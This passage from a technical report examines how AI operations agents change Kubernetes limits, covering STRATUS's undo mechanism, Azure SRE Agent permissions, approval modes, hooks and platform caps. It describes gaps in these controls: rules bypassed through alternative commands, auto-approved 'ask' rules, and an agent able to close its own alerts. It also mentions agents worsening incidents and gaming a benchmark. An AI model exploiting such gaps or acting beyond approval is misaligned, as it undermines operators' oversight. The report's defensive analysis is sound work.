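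Severity may rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade stops a service, which raises the severity from 15 to 22, and then restarts it, which lowers the severity to 11. STRATUS keeps this change. If the new version is faulty and the severity ends at 30, STRATUS returns the system to its earlier state, where the severity was 15.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

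1. Only one agent at a time can change the system.
2. Undoing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly.
3. Each attempt has a limited number of commands, 20 by default.

The proof goes step by step. Reading changes nothing, an attempt that STRATUS keeps doesn't raise the severity, and an attempt that it undoes returns the system to a state that was already within the limit. But the proof assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents only read. In a real system traffic rises and leaks grow, so the guarantee covers an agent's changes at the moment of the check and gives little assurance about the next day.

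The rule also keeps changes that leave severity the same. If an agent raises a memory limit when the fault is a missing environment variable, the higher limit stays. Because the severity score is a sum, an attempt that clears three alerts on one service and causes two on another counts as an improvement if all alerts have the same weight.

### How an attempt is undone and tried again

Kubernetes stores a description of how each resource should look and keeps adjusting the system to match. STRATUS can therefore undo most changes by restoring the old description. It records each change and the state before it on a stack, and undoes changes from newest to oldest. It refuses or replaces commands it can't reverse. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

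After attempting a fix, STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, whether test requests succeed and whether the system's components are running. Combining the checks helps because a single check can miss a failure. In one problem, a service was running the wrong program file, and 115 of 117 test requests failed even though all its pods looked healthy.

If a check fails, STRATUS undoes the attempt, writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again, up to nine times. Undoing every failed attempt is stricter than the formal rule, which would keep a failed attempt that did no harm.

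The paper reproduces one run in which a hotel booking application's databases couldn't start because the definitions of their storage were missing. STRATUS first created a definition with the wrong storage provider. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the provider afterwards, so the mistake would have blocked the correct repair. STRATUS deleted the definition, and on its second attempt it created all six correctly. It then waited 300 seconds before testing, and every request succeeded. The 15 seconds it had waited earlier in the run would probably have been too short for this repair, because several programs were still restarting. An agent that tests too soon can therefore reject a good repair as well as accept a bad one.

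### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They compared it with each benchmark's own reference agent and, on AIOpsLab, with two others called Flash and ReAct. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
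| Benchmark's reference agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Flash | 38.5% | not tested |
| ReAct | 23.1% | not tested |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, no retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it. The researchers attribute the difference to failed attempts leaving the system in a worse state, which makes the next attempt harder. Repeated attempts take time and money, though. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the reference agent.

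Undo made no difference on ITBench, where STRATUS solved eight problems through the pod-restart loophole described in the previous section. Chen and colleagues point out that, without undo, side effects that trigger no alert could still build up.

The size of the benefit on AIOpsLab is uncertain because the test had only 13 problems. The success rate also fell to between 33% and 56% when the researchers raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. Still, the drop from nine solved problems to three is large, and the storage example shows how undo can determine whether a problem gets solved. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a review from November 2026, cites only benchmark results for STRATUS, while several other operations agents have reports from production, all written by the companies that built them.

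One of the nine problems was a service whose replica count was set to zero, so raising a limit was the correct repair.

### The rule applied to the four settings

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether STRATUS's formal rule would keep harmful limit increases. This report applies the rule to invented services from earlier sections. In each case, the severity score is no higher a few minutes after the change, so the rule would keep the change.

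| Change | Measurement that reveals the problem | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout from 1 to 5 seconds | 99th percentile of latency | about a minute |
| Retries from two to five | highest possible load on the downstream service | none, but it takes a calculation |
| Memory limit from 512 to 1,024 MiB | slope of memory use | 6 hours of steady traffic, or more than a day if traffic varies |
| Replicas from 20 to 200 | cost per request | minutes |
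| Replicas from 20 to 30 | connections to the database | until the daily peak |

**Timeout.** In the example from the section on DynamoDB, the longer timeout stops the errors from the slow 5% of calls. Within a minute the service has handled 12,000 requests, 600 of them slow, so the rise in 99th-percentile latency is unmistakable. STRATUS could include this rise in its severity score if the service-level agreement had a latency target. As built, it only counts failed test requests, and the researchers withheld raw measurements from the agents because the agents interpret numbers poorly. The larger danger is a complete hang, which no measurement shows in advance, but the earlier check of the timeout against the thread pool reveals it.

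If every attempt fails, a downstream service that normally receives 300 requests a second will receive 900 with two retries and 1,800 with five. If it can handle 1,000, only the first setting is safe. But when 10% of attempts fail independently, raising the retry count from two to five increases the load by only about 0.1%, which is too little to notice. An agent therefore has to calculate the worst case before it makes the change.

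**Memory limit.** Comparing the leaking program's memory at the same hour on successive days won't reveal the leak if a daily release restarts the program in between, because both readings would be the same. A team could leave one replica out of the next release so that it keeps running. Its memory would be 520 MiB after 6 hours and 1,000 MiB after 30, just before it is killed.

When a slow database causes the delay, going from 20 replicas to 200 leaves the latency alert on and the severity unchanged, so the agent doesn't undo the change. At 400 requests a second and $0.10 per replica-hour, the cost of a million requests rises from $1.39 to $13.89. The agent can calculate this from the replica count without waiting for billing data. A smaller increase, to 30 replicas, might fix a real shortage of capacity but later exceed the database's limit of 500 connections. If each replica opens 12 connections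 at a quiet hour and 20 at the peak, the total rises from 360 to 600.

Microsoft's experience with software releases supports using two observation periods. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors releases in the Azure cloud and stops harmful ones. The system looks for immediate faults in the hour after a change and for slower ones over 30 days. Most catastrophic problems appeared within the hour, but one fault was discovered more than 32 hours after its release. An operations agent could likewise use a short check to decide whether users are safe and a longer one to decide whether the incident is over.

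### Why waiting longer isn't enough

The longer an agent waits before judging a change, the more other things change too. Traffic may fall by itself and clear the alert, making it look as if the limit increase worked. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its SRE workbook, calls before-and-after comparisons risky for similar reasons. It recommends a canary, which applies the change to a small part of the system and compares that part with the rest over the same period. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour can miss them. Benchmarks allow an even better comparison, a run with the same faults and no agent, which Tian and colleagues used. Production incidents can't be replayed that way.

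A canary works well for a memory limit, because a replica with a higher limit leaks in the same way as the others. It can be misleading for retries. If 5% of callers in the example get five retries and the rest keep two, demand in a complete failure is 300 × (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 6) = 945 a second. That is under the capacity of 1,000, so the canary would pass even if a complete failure happened during the test. Giving every caller five retries would then risk a lasting outage.

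Long observation periods also conflict with STRATUS's assumption that no other agent changes the system while an attempt is open. Locking the system for 30 hours is impractical for a team that releases every day, and if other people do make changes, restoring the old state could erase their work. The slow checks therefore have to come after STRATUS has accepted the change, when it can no longer guarantee an exact undo.

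### What undo can't restore

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a change is hard to undo perfectly when it affects an application's own data or systems outside the cluster. Restoring a setting doesn't reverse what happened while the new value was in effect.

An overload can continue after the change that made it worse is undone. In the retry example from the section on metastable failures, a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second is stuck with 2,400 attempts a second because its callers retry three times. Suppose an agent raises the count to five, sees no improvement and undoes the change. Demand falls from 3,600 attempts a second back to 2,400, and the outage continues. Each minute at five retries has also added about 72,000 more attempts to the queue than three retries would have.

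Undoing a change can take a long time to help, even when the old setting was safe. If the callers originally had no retries and the agent restores that setting five minutes after the stall ends, about 437,000 attempts are waiting. The queue shrinks by 400 a second, so requests keep failing for another 18 minutes. If the agent checked after 15 seconds, it would treat the undo as a failure. In 2020, Kinesis likewise stayed down long after engineers had removed the new servers, until they had restarted the others.

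Undoing a memory increase can itself cause a failure. After a day, the leaking program uses 880 MiB, so restoring the 512 MiB limit requires a restart.

Removing unnecessary replicas stops further charges but doesn't recover the money already spent. Undoing a change also can't take back payments or messages that a program has already sent. For such effects, an agent needs a compensating action, such as a refund, which may not exist or may fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which agents paid twice after returning to a saved checkpoint.

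*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and even fewer could roll back effects outside the agent. *POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS for building its undo path from commands it has already run, because nobody can review that path before the agent acts.

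## Caps, expiry dates and approvals: Kubernetes and the Azure SRE Agent

Undo works only after a change has taken effect, and it can't reverse everything. Guardrails restrict which changes an agent can make. A Kubernetes cluster run by Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is a useful example because Microsoft documents the agent's controls in detail and Kubernetes has several built-in caps.

### What the agent can change

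The agent acts through a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for it. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer chooses between two permission levels. A Reader agent can view resources, logs and measurements, and a Privileged agent can also change many of the resources in the groups the customer assigns to it.

At the Reader level, the agent can still make a change if an administrator agrees to lend it their permissions for that one operation. Both levels also include a role that lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole Azure subscription, which may cover many systems. The agent needs this role to manage alerts, but because it can close them itself, a cleared alert is weaker evidence of a repair, and a team should also check the underlying measurement.

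Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* says that, with write access, the agent can run any Azure command-line command its identity permits, such as resizing virtual machines or updating an app's scaling settings. It can also change a Kubernetes cluster through the command-line tool kubectl. Built-in checks block deletions, access to stored passwords and keys, and changes to any resource with a read-only lock. Most of these checks guard against destructive commands, so they don't stop limit increases. The locks cover only changes made through Azure, so kubectl could still raise a replica count inside a locked cluster.

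On April 10, 2026, Microsoft demonstrated the Azure SRE Agent on a test cluster. An order service needed about 50 MiB of memory but had a limit of 20 MiB. The agent found exit code 137, which pointed to an out-of-memory kill, and raised the limit to 128 MiB. The service's memory use settled at 74 MiB, and the repair took about four minutes. In another test, a program crashed at startup with exit code 1, so the agent ruled out an out-of-memory kill. It found that the program had too little CPU time to start and raised its CPU limit. Some agents in SREGym failed to make this distinction and diagnosed a memory problem when the actual cause was a rejected password.

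The demonstration used limits that really were too low, so it doesn't show whether the agent would recognise a leak. In its explanation, the agent also miscalculated the service's normal memory use as 12.8 times the old limit, when 50 / 20 is 2.5. The mistake did no harm here, but it is a reason to set numerical limits with ordinary code.

### Review mode, autonomous mode and extra rules

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes for the Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes an infrastructure change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards.

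New agents start in Review mode, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so customers must change the default to follow its advice. It also suggests that customers watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds they always approve. Datadog suggests similar guardrails, and the same warning about leaks applies.

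Customers can add rules that allow a command, deny it or make the agent ask first. But according to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, the agent approves "ask" rules automatically in Autonomous mode. If a team writes "ask before `kubectl scale`" and leaves its incident plan in Autonomous mode, which is the default, the agent runs the command without asking anyone.

A "deny" rule applies in both modes and matches the text of a command. It can forbid `kubectl scale` altogether, but it isn't suited to enforcing a limit such as "at most 25 replicas". The agent could also change the replica count with `kubectl patch`, which a rule against `kubectl scale` wouldn't match.

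Hooks are more precise, because a hook can be a short script that checks the number proposed in each command before it runs, then denies the command or asks a person to approve it. The agent waits for that person's answer even in Autonomous mode. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes some risky defaults. If the script crashes, the command still runs unless the customer has chosen to block it. A hook that explicitly allows a command overrides even a "deny" rule. Microsoft warns that a list of forbidden commands misses any way of writing a command that its author didn't anticipate.

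Amazon gives its agent less freedom. AWS requires a person to approve every infrastructure change proposed by AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent). AWS lists seven example mitigations, four of which increase capacity or a rate limit. Two deal with a DynamoDB database that is rejecting requests. The agent may recommend undoing a recent code change if it made the program use the database inefficiently, or adding write capacity if the load has outgrown it.

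Takayama (2026) tested these controls on AWS DevOps Agent in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer gives the agent a role that caps its permissions, and each approval produces temporary credentials for that one operation. AWS's ready-made role permits almost everything except managing identities and permissions, so customers who want tighter limits must write their own. The agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, which predates the agent's write access, describes the agent's access to Kubernetes clusters as read-only.

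### Caps in the platform

The platform can also enforce limits that don't depend on the agent's settings. Several apply to a namespace, a named division of a Kubernetes cluster that often belongs to one team.

| Control | What it caps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| LimitRange | memory and processor time for each container or pod | the number of replicas |
| ResourceQuota | total memory, processor time and number of pods in a namespace | how services share the total |
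| Autoscaler maximum | replicas of one service, or machines in a cluster | services without an autoscaler |
| Admission policy | values in a requested change to the cluster | application code and, usually, live measurements |
| Cloud quota | processor cores and other resources in an account, usually by region | which service uses them and what they cost |

LimitRange and ResourceQuota check pods when Kubernetes creates them, so a rejected change can still reduce a service's capacity. Suppose a service has ten replicas with 512 MiB of memory each, the LimitRange allows at most 1 GiB, and an agent raises the setting to 2 GiB. Kubernetes accepts the new configuration, then rejects every pod it tries to create from it. By default, a rolling update may take up to a quarter of the replicas out of service, rounded down, so Kubernetes stops two of the old pods. The other eight now receive 25% more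 traffic each.

An admission policy can prevent this by rejecting the configuration change before any pod stops. It can also limit the size of each change by comparing the new value with the old one, and it can apply only to changes made under the agent's identity. The policy has to cover `kubectl scale` separately, because that command changes the replica count by a different route from an ordinary edit.

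A ResourceQuota protects the rest of the cluster, but it doesn't protect services in the same namespace from one another. Suppose a namespace has a quota of 24 GiB. The ten replicas use 5 GiB and other services use 8 GiB, which leaves 11 GiB. Doubling the memory limit of the ten replicas leaves only 6 GiB. If another service then needs 8 GiB more to handle a rise in traffic, Kubernetes will refuse some of its new pods.

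Cloud quotas are even coarser and mainly useful for stopping the most extreme mistakes. At a hypothetical price of $0.05 per core-hour, a quota of 500 cores allows spending of $25 an hour, or $18,250 a month.

These caps are settings too, so the agent must not be able to change them. Its role in the cluster could let it edit services but not quotas, autoscaler maximums or admission policies. Its Azure identity needs similar restrictions, because one Azure command can raise the maximum number of machines.

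### Timeouts and retries need their own limits

Resource quotas don't cap timeouts or retry counts. These are often set in an application's code, its configuration file or a service mesh, a layer of small programs that carry calls between services.

In Istio, a widely used service mesh, teams can set timeouts and retries in Kubernetes configuration objects. An admission policy can therefore reject a timeout above 1.5 seconds or a retry count above two. If the values are in the application's code instead, a test has to check them before release.

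A team also needs to know about both layers of retries. By default, Istio makes up to two retries for certain kinds of failure. If the application also makes two retries, one request can become 3 × 3 = 9 attempts. Raising the application's retry count to five makes that 6 × 3 = 18. A retry budget would limit the total, but a cap on only one layer would not.

### A speed limit on automatic failover

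A cap can also limit how fast automation acts. Amazon announced such a limit after its October 2025 outage, when automatic safety checks removed working capacity from its Network Load Balancers, which spread connections over many servers.

According to AWS, the health-checking system began using new servers before their network settings had arrived. Checks alternately failed and passed on healthy equipment, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took capacity in whole zones (separate groups of data centres) out of service. Some load balancers then had too little capacity left.

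AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. AWS then said it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover.

AWS didn't give the size of the limit, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a load balancer has 100 servers in each of three zones and needs 180 to handle its traffic. If false alarms cause two zones to be removed, only 100 servers remain and the service is overloaded. A rule that allows the removal of at most 20% of capacity would leave at least 240.

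When a zone really does fail, the same rule lets the load balancer remove only 60 of the 100 dead servers. Of the 240 servers that remain, 40 are dead, so about one new connection in six fails. A person or a second, independent check must be able to lift the limit quickly.

Kubernetes' replica autoscaler also limits how fast it adds replicas, but the default is loose. Every 15 seconds it can double the number of replicas or add four, whichever is more. The runaway autoscaler from the section on cloud bills could go from 20 replicas to 200 in about a minute. A limit of five new replicas every ten minutes would stretch this to six hours. That would give somebody time to notice that latency hasn't improved, but it would be far too slow for a sudden rush of customers.

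### One policy for all four settings

The policy below draws together the cases and calculations so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It applies to changes an agent makes without approval. The ceilings come from the invented services in earlier sections, except the memory ceiling, which depends on how much memory the machines have spare. The steps and expiry times are judgement calls.

| Setting | Ceiling | Largest step | Precondition | Expires after |
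|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 1.5 seconds (300 threads / 200 requests a second), within the caller's deadline | 50% | the downstream service still answers most calls | 24 hours |
| Retries | two, because 300 × 3 attempts fit a capacity of 1,000 and 300 × 4 don't | one | the downstream service isn't overloaded, and most second attempts succeed | 1 hour |
| Memory | 1,536 MiB | double | Kubernetes recorded an out-of-memory kill, and the agent hasn't raised this limit in the past 30 days | 24 hours |
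| Replicas | 25, including extra copies during a release (500 connections / 20 each) | 25% | the existing replicas are short of processor time | 4 hours |

Every increase also opens a repair ticket with a named owner. Only a person can extend an increase or go above the ceiling. An admission policy can enforce many of the ceilings and steps, but checking the preconditions requires live measurements, so a hook or a separate approval program has to do it. Another program, outside the agent's control, handles the expiry.

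Some services will have no room for more replicas under their ceiling. The service with 20 replicas already reaches 25 during a release, so the agent can't add any until the team reduces the connections per replica or installs a connection pooler.

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday, Kubernetes kills the leaking program from the section on memory at its 512 MiB limit. The program has ten replicas and shares the 24 GiB quota described above. The agent asks for 2,048 MiB, and the policy handles the request as follows:

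1. The request exceeds the ceiling of 1,536 MiB and is four times the old limit. The hook denies it and gives the largest permitted value, 1,024 MiB, which the agent then requests.
2. Kubernetes has recorded the kill, and this is the first increase in 30 days, so the request meets the precondition.
3. Ten replicas at 1 GiB plus the other services' 8 GiB come to 18 GiB. A release adds up to three extra copies by default, for a total of 21 GiB, so the change fits the quota.
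4. The agent makes the change, which restarts the program. The policy opens a ticket for the team that owns it and sets the expiry for 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

At 4 p.m. on Monday, each replica uses 520 MiB, 120 MiB more than at the start, although traffic has been steady. An automatic check adds this to the ticket as a suspected leak. When the temporary limit expires on Tuesday morning, each replica uses 880 MiB, too much for the old limit, so the policy pages the owner instead of restoring that limit. The owner can extend the temporary limit and schedule restarts until the fix is ready.

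Without a restart, the replicas would reach 1,024 MiB at about 5:12 p.m. on Tuesday, so the owner has seven hours. If the agent had received the 2,048 MiB it requested, the replicas would have failed at about 8:24 p.m. on Thursday, possibly with no ticket and nobody looking for a leak.

An expiry date is safe for the other settings only if the old value works again by then. If traffic has really grown, removing the extra replicas after four hours would bring back the overload. The expiry program should check current demand first and page the owner if the old value would not work.

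### When a cap blocks a needed increase

Caps also block good repairs. Microsoft's demonstration correctly raised the limit from 20 to 128 MiB, which is 6.4 times the old limit. Under the policy above, the agent could raise it only to 40 MiB, and the service would crash again. The next step, to 80 MiB, would be just enough, but it would need a person's approval as the second increase in 30 days. For small programs, a better maximum step would be a doubling or 128 MiB, whichever is more.

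Takayama's first test of the AWS agent ran into a similar problem. Takayama had deleted a network rule so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but couldn't carry it out because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In a second test, the agent restored a missing network route after Takayama approved the change.

A cap can also trigger an alert that looks like a reason to raise it. When a cluster's machines are full and its autoscaler is at its maximum, new pods can't start. AKS Learning's *SRE on-call guide*, an unofficial guide to Microsoft's Kubernetes service, lists two fixes: raise the maximum, or reduce the resources that the pods reserve. Either may be right, but if an agent always chooses the first, the maximum no longer limits the cluster's size.

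How strict a cap should be depends on how quickly each kind of mistake does damage. If a shop loses $20,000 an hour when it is down, a replica cap that keeps it down for 45 minutes by delaying a needed increase costs it $15,000. Running 180 unnecessary replicas for that long, at $0.10 an hour each, costs $13.50. A high ceiling with a short expiry therefore makes more sense than a low ceiling for replicas that don't strain a shared database. Retries need a strict ceiling because extra ones can turn a brief fault into a lasting outage within seconds, before an expiry date would take effect.

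Teams can assess these drawbacks before they turn a rule on. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes an AWS service, now in preview, that checks an agent's actions against a company's rules from outside the agent. Before a team accepts a new rule, the service shows which recorded actions the rule would have blocked. If a proposed ceiling would have blocked ten past increases and engineers judge eight of them correct, the ceiling is probably too low.

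### Should an agent answer the pager first?

Even with good caps, a company has to decide whether an agent may act before a person knows about the incident. Tane, who is building a product in this field, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that agents should respond first and page an engineer only when they can't work out the problem.

Tane argues that companies set alert thresholds high because each false alarm may wake somebody. An agent can investigate far more alerts while taking little of anyone's time, including a p99 latency that has crept up by 3%. This would help with the slowdowns and leaks that a limit increase hides. Tane also wants an investigation to end in a proposed code change, with supporting evidence, that an engineer accepts or rejects.

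Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that agents will probably handle many incidents well but that the exceptions could be very bad. An agent on call is a control system, and a complex control system can fail in ways that are hard to understand. Hochstein expects an incident in which agents try several repairs, make things worse and only then involve people. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the effects of the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more.

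Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can recognize a problem it can't handle. The benchmarks partly support Hochstein, since some agents left users worse off and others held on to wrong explanations, although newer models have done much better. Hochstein doubts that better models will be easier to predict, and points to a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways no human colleague would have. That evidence is indirect because the incident didn't involve repairing a service.

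Practitioners also set different limits on automation. Anthropic uses its model Claude as the first responder for failed software builds and deployments. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude reads the alerts and uses written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. Yet Alex Palcuie, an Anthropic reliability engineer, says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that Claude is excellent at reading logs but still confuses correlation with causation.

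The game company Krafton keeps people in charge. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, its engineer Junghun Kim said that AI can still misjudge an incident and that the risk is too high when an action is hard to reverse. Even without an autonomous agent in control, Krafton's average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, which Kim credits more to better incident processes and tools than to AI.

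In Hochstein's scenario, engineers would also need a way to stop an agent during an incident. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. An operations team would need a switch that an engineer can also use by hand, and it should cancel the agent's queued changes.

The software company LaunchDarkly has taken a middle course. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that turn an alert into a proposed code change:

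1. A triage agent investigates the alert. If it is at least moderately confident that the incident is real and that something can be done, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket.
2. A validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it or pass it to a person.
3. An implementation agent makes the change and opens a pull request, with the on-call engineer as reviewer.

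This gives an engineer a chance to ask why the program needs more memory before a limit increase becomes permanent. The validator may catch a hasty diagnosis, but two agents that see the same low memory limit can make the same mistake. The process is also too slow during an outage if the engineer is asleep. A company could let the agent make a small, temporary increase immediately and require a reviewed pull request for anything permanent.

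Approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer examines the change. Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, would already let an agent handle on-call alerts if a person still merged the fix. But according to DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Dhandala's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. An engineer who rarely reads code is unlikely to question a doubled memory limit at 3 a.m., so the cap and the expiry date still matter after a person has approved the change.
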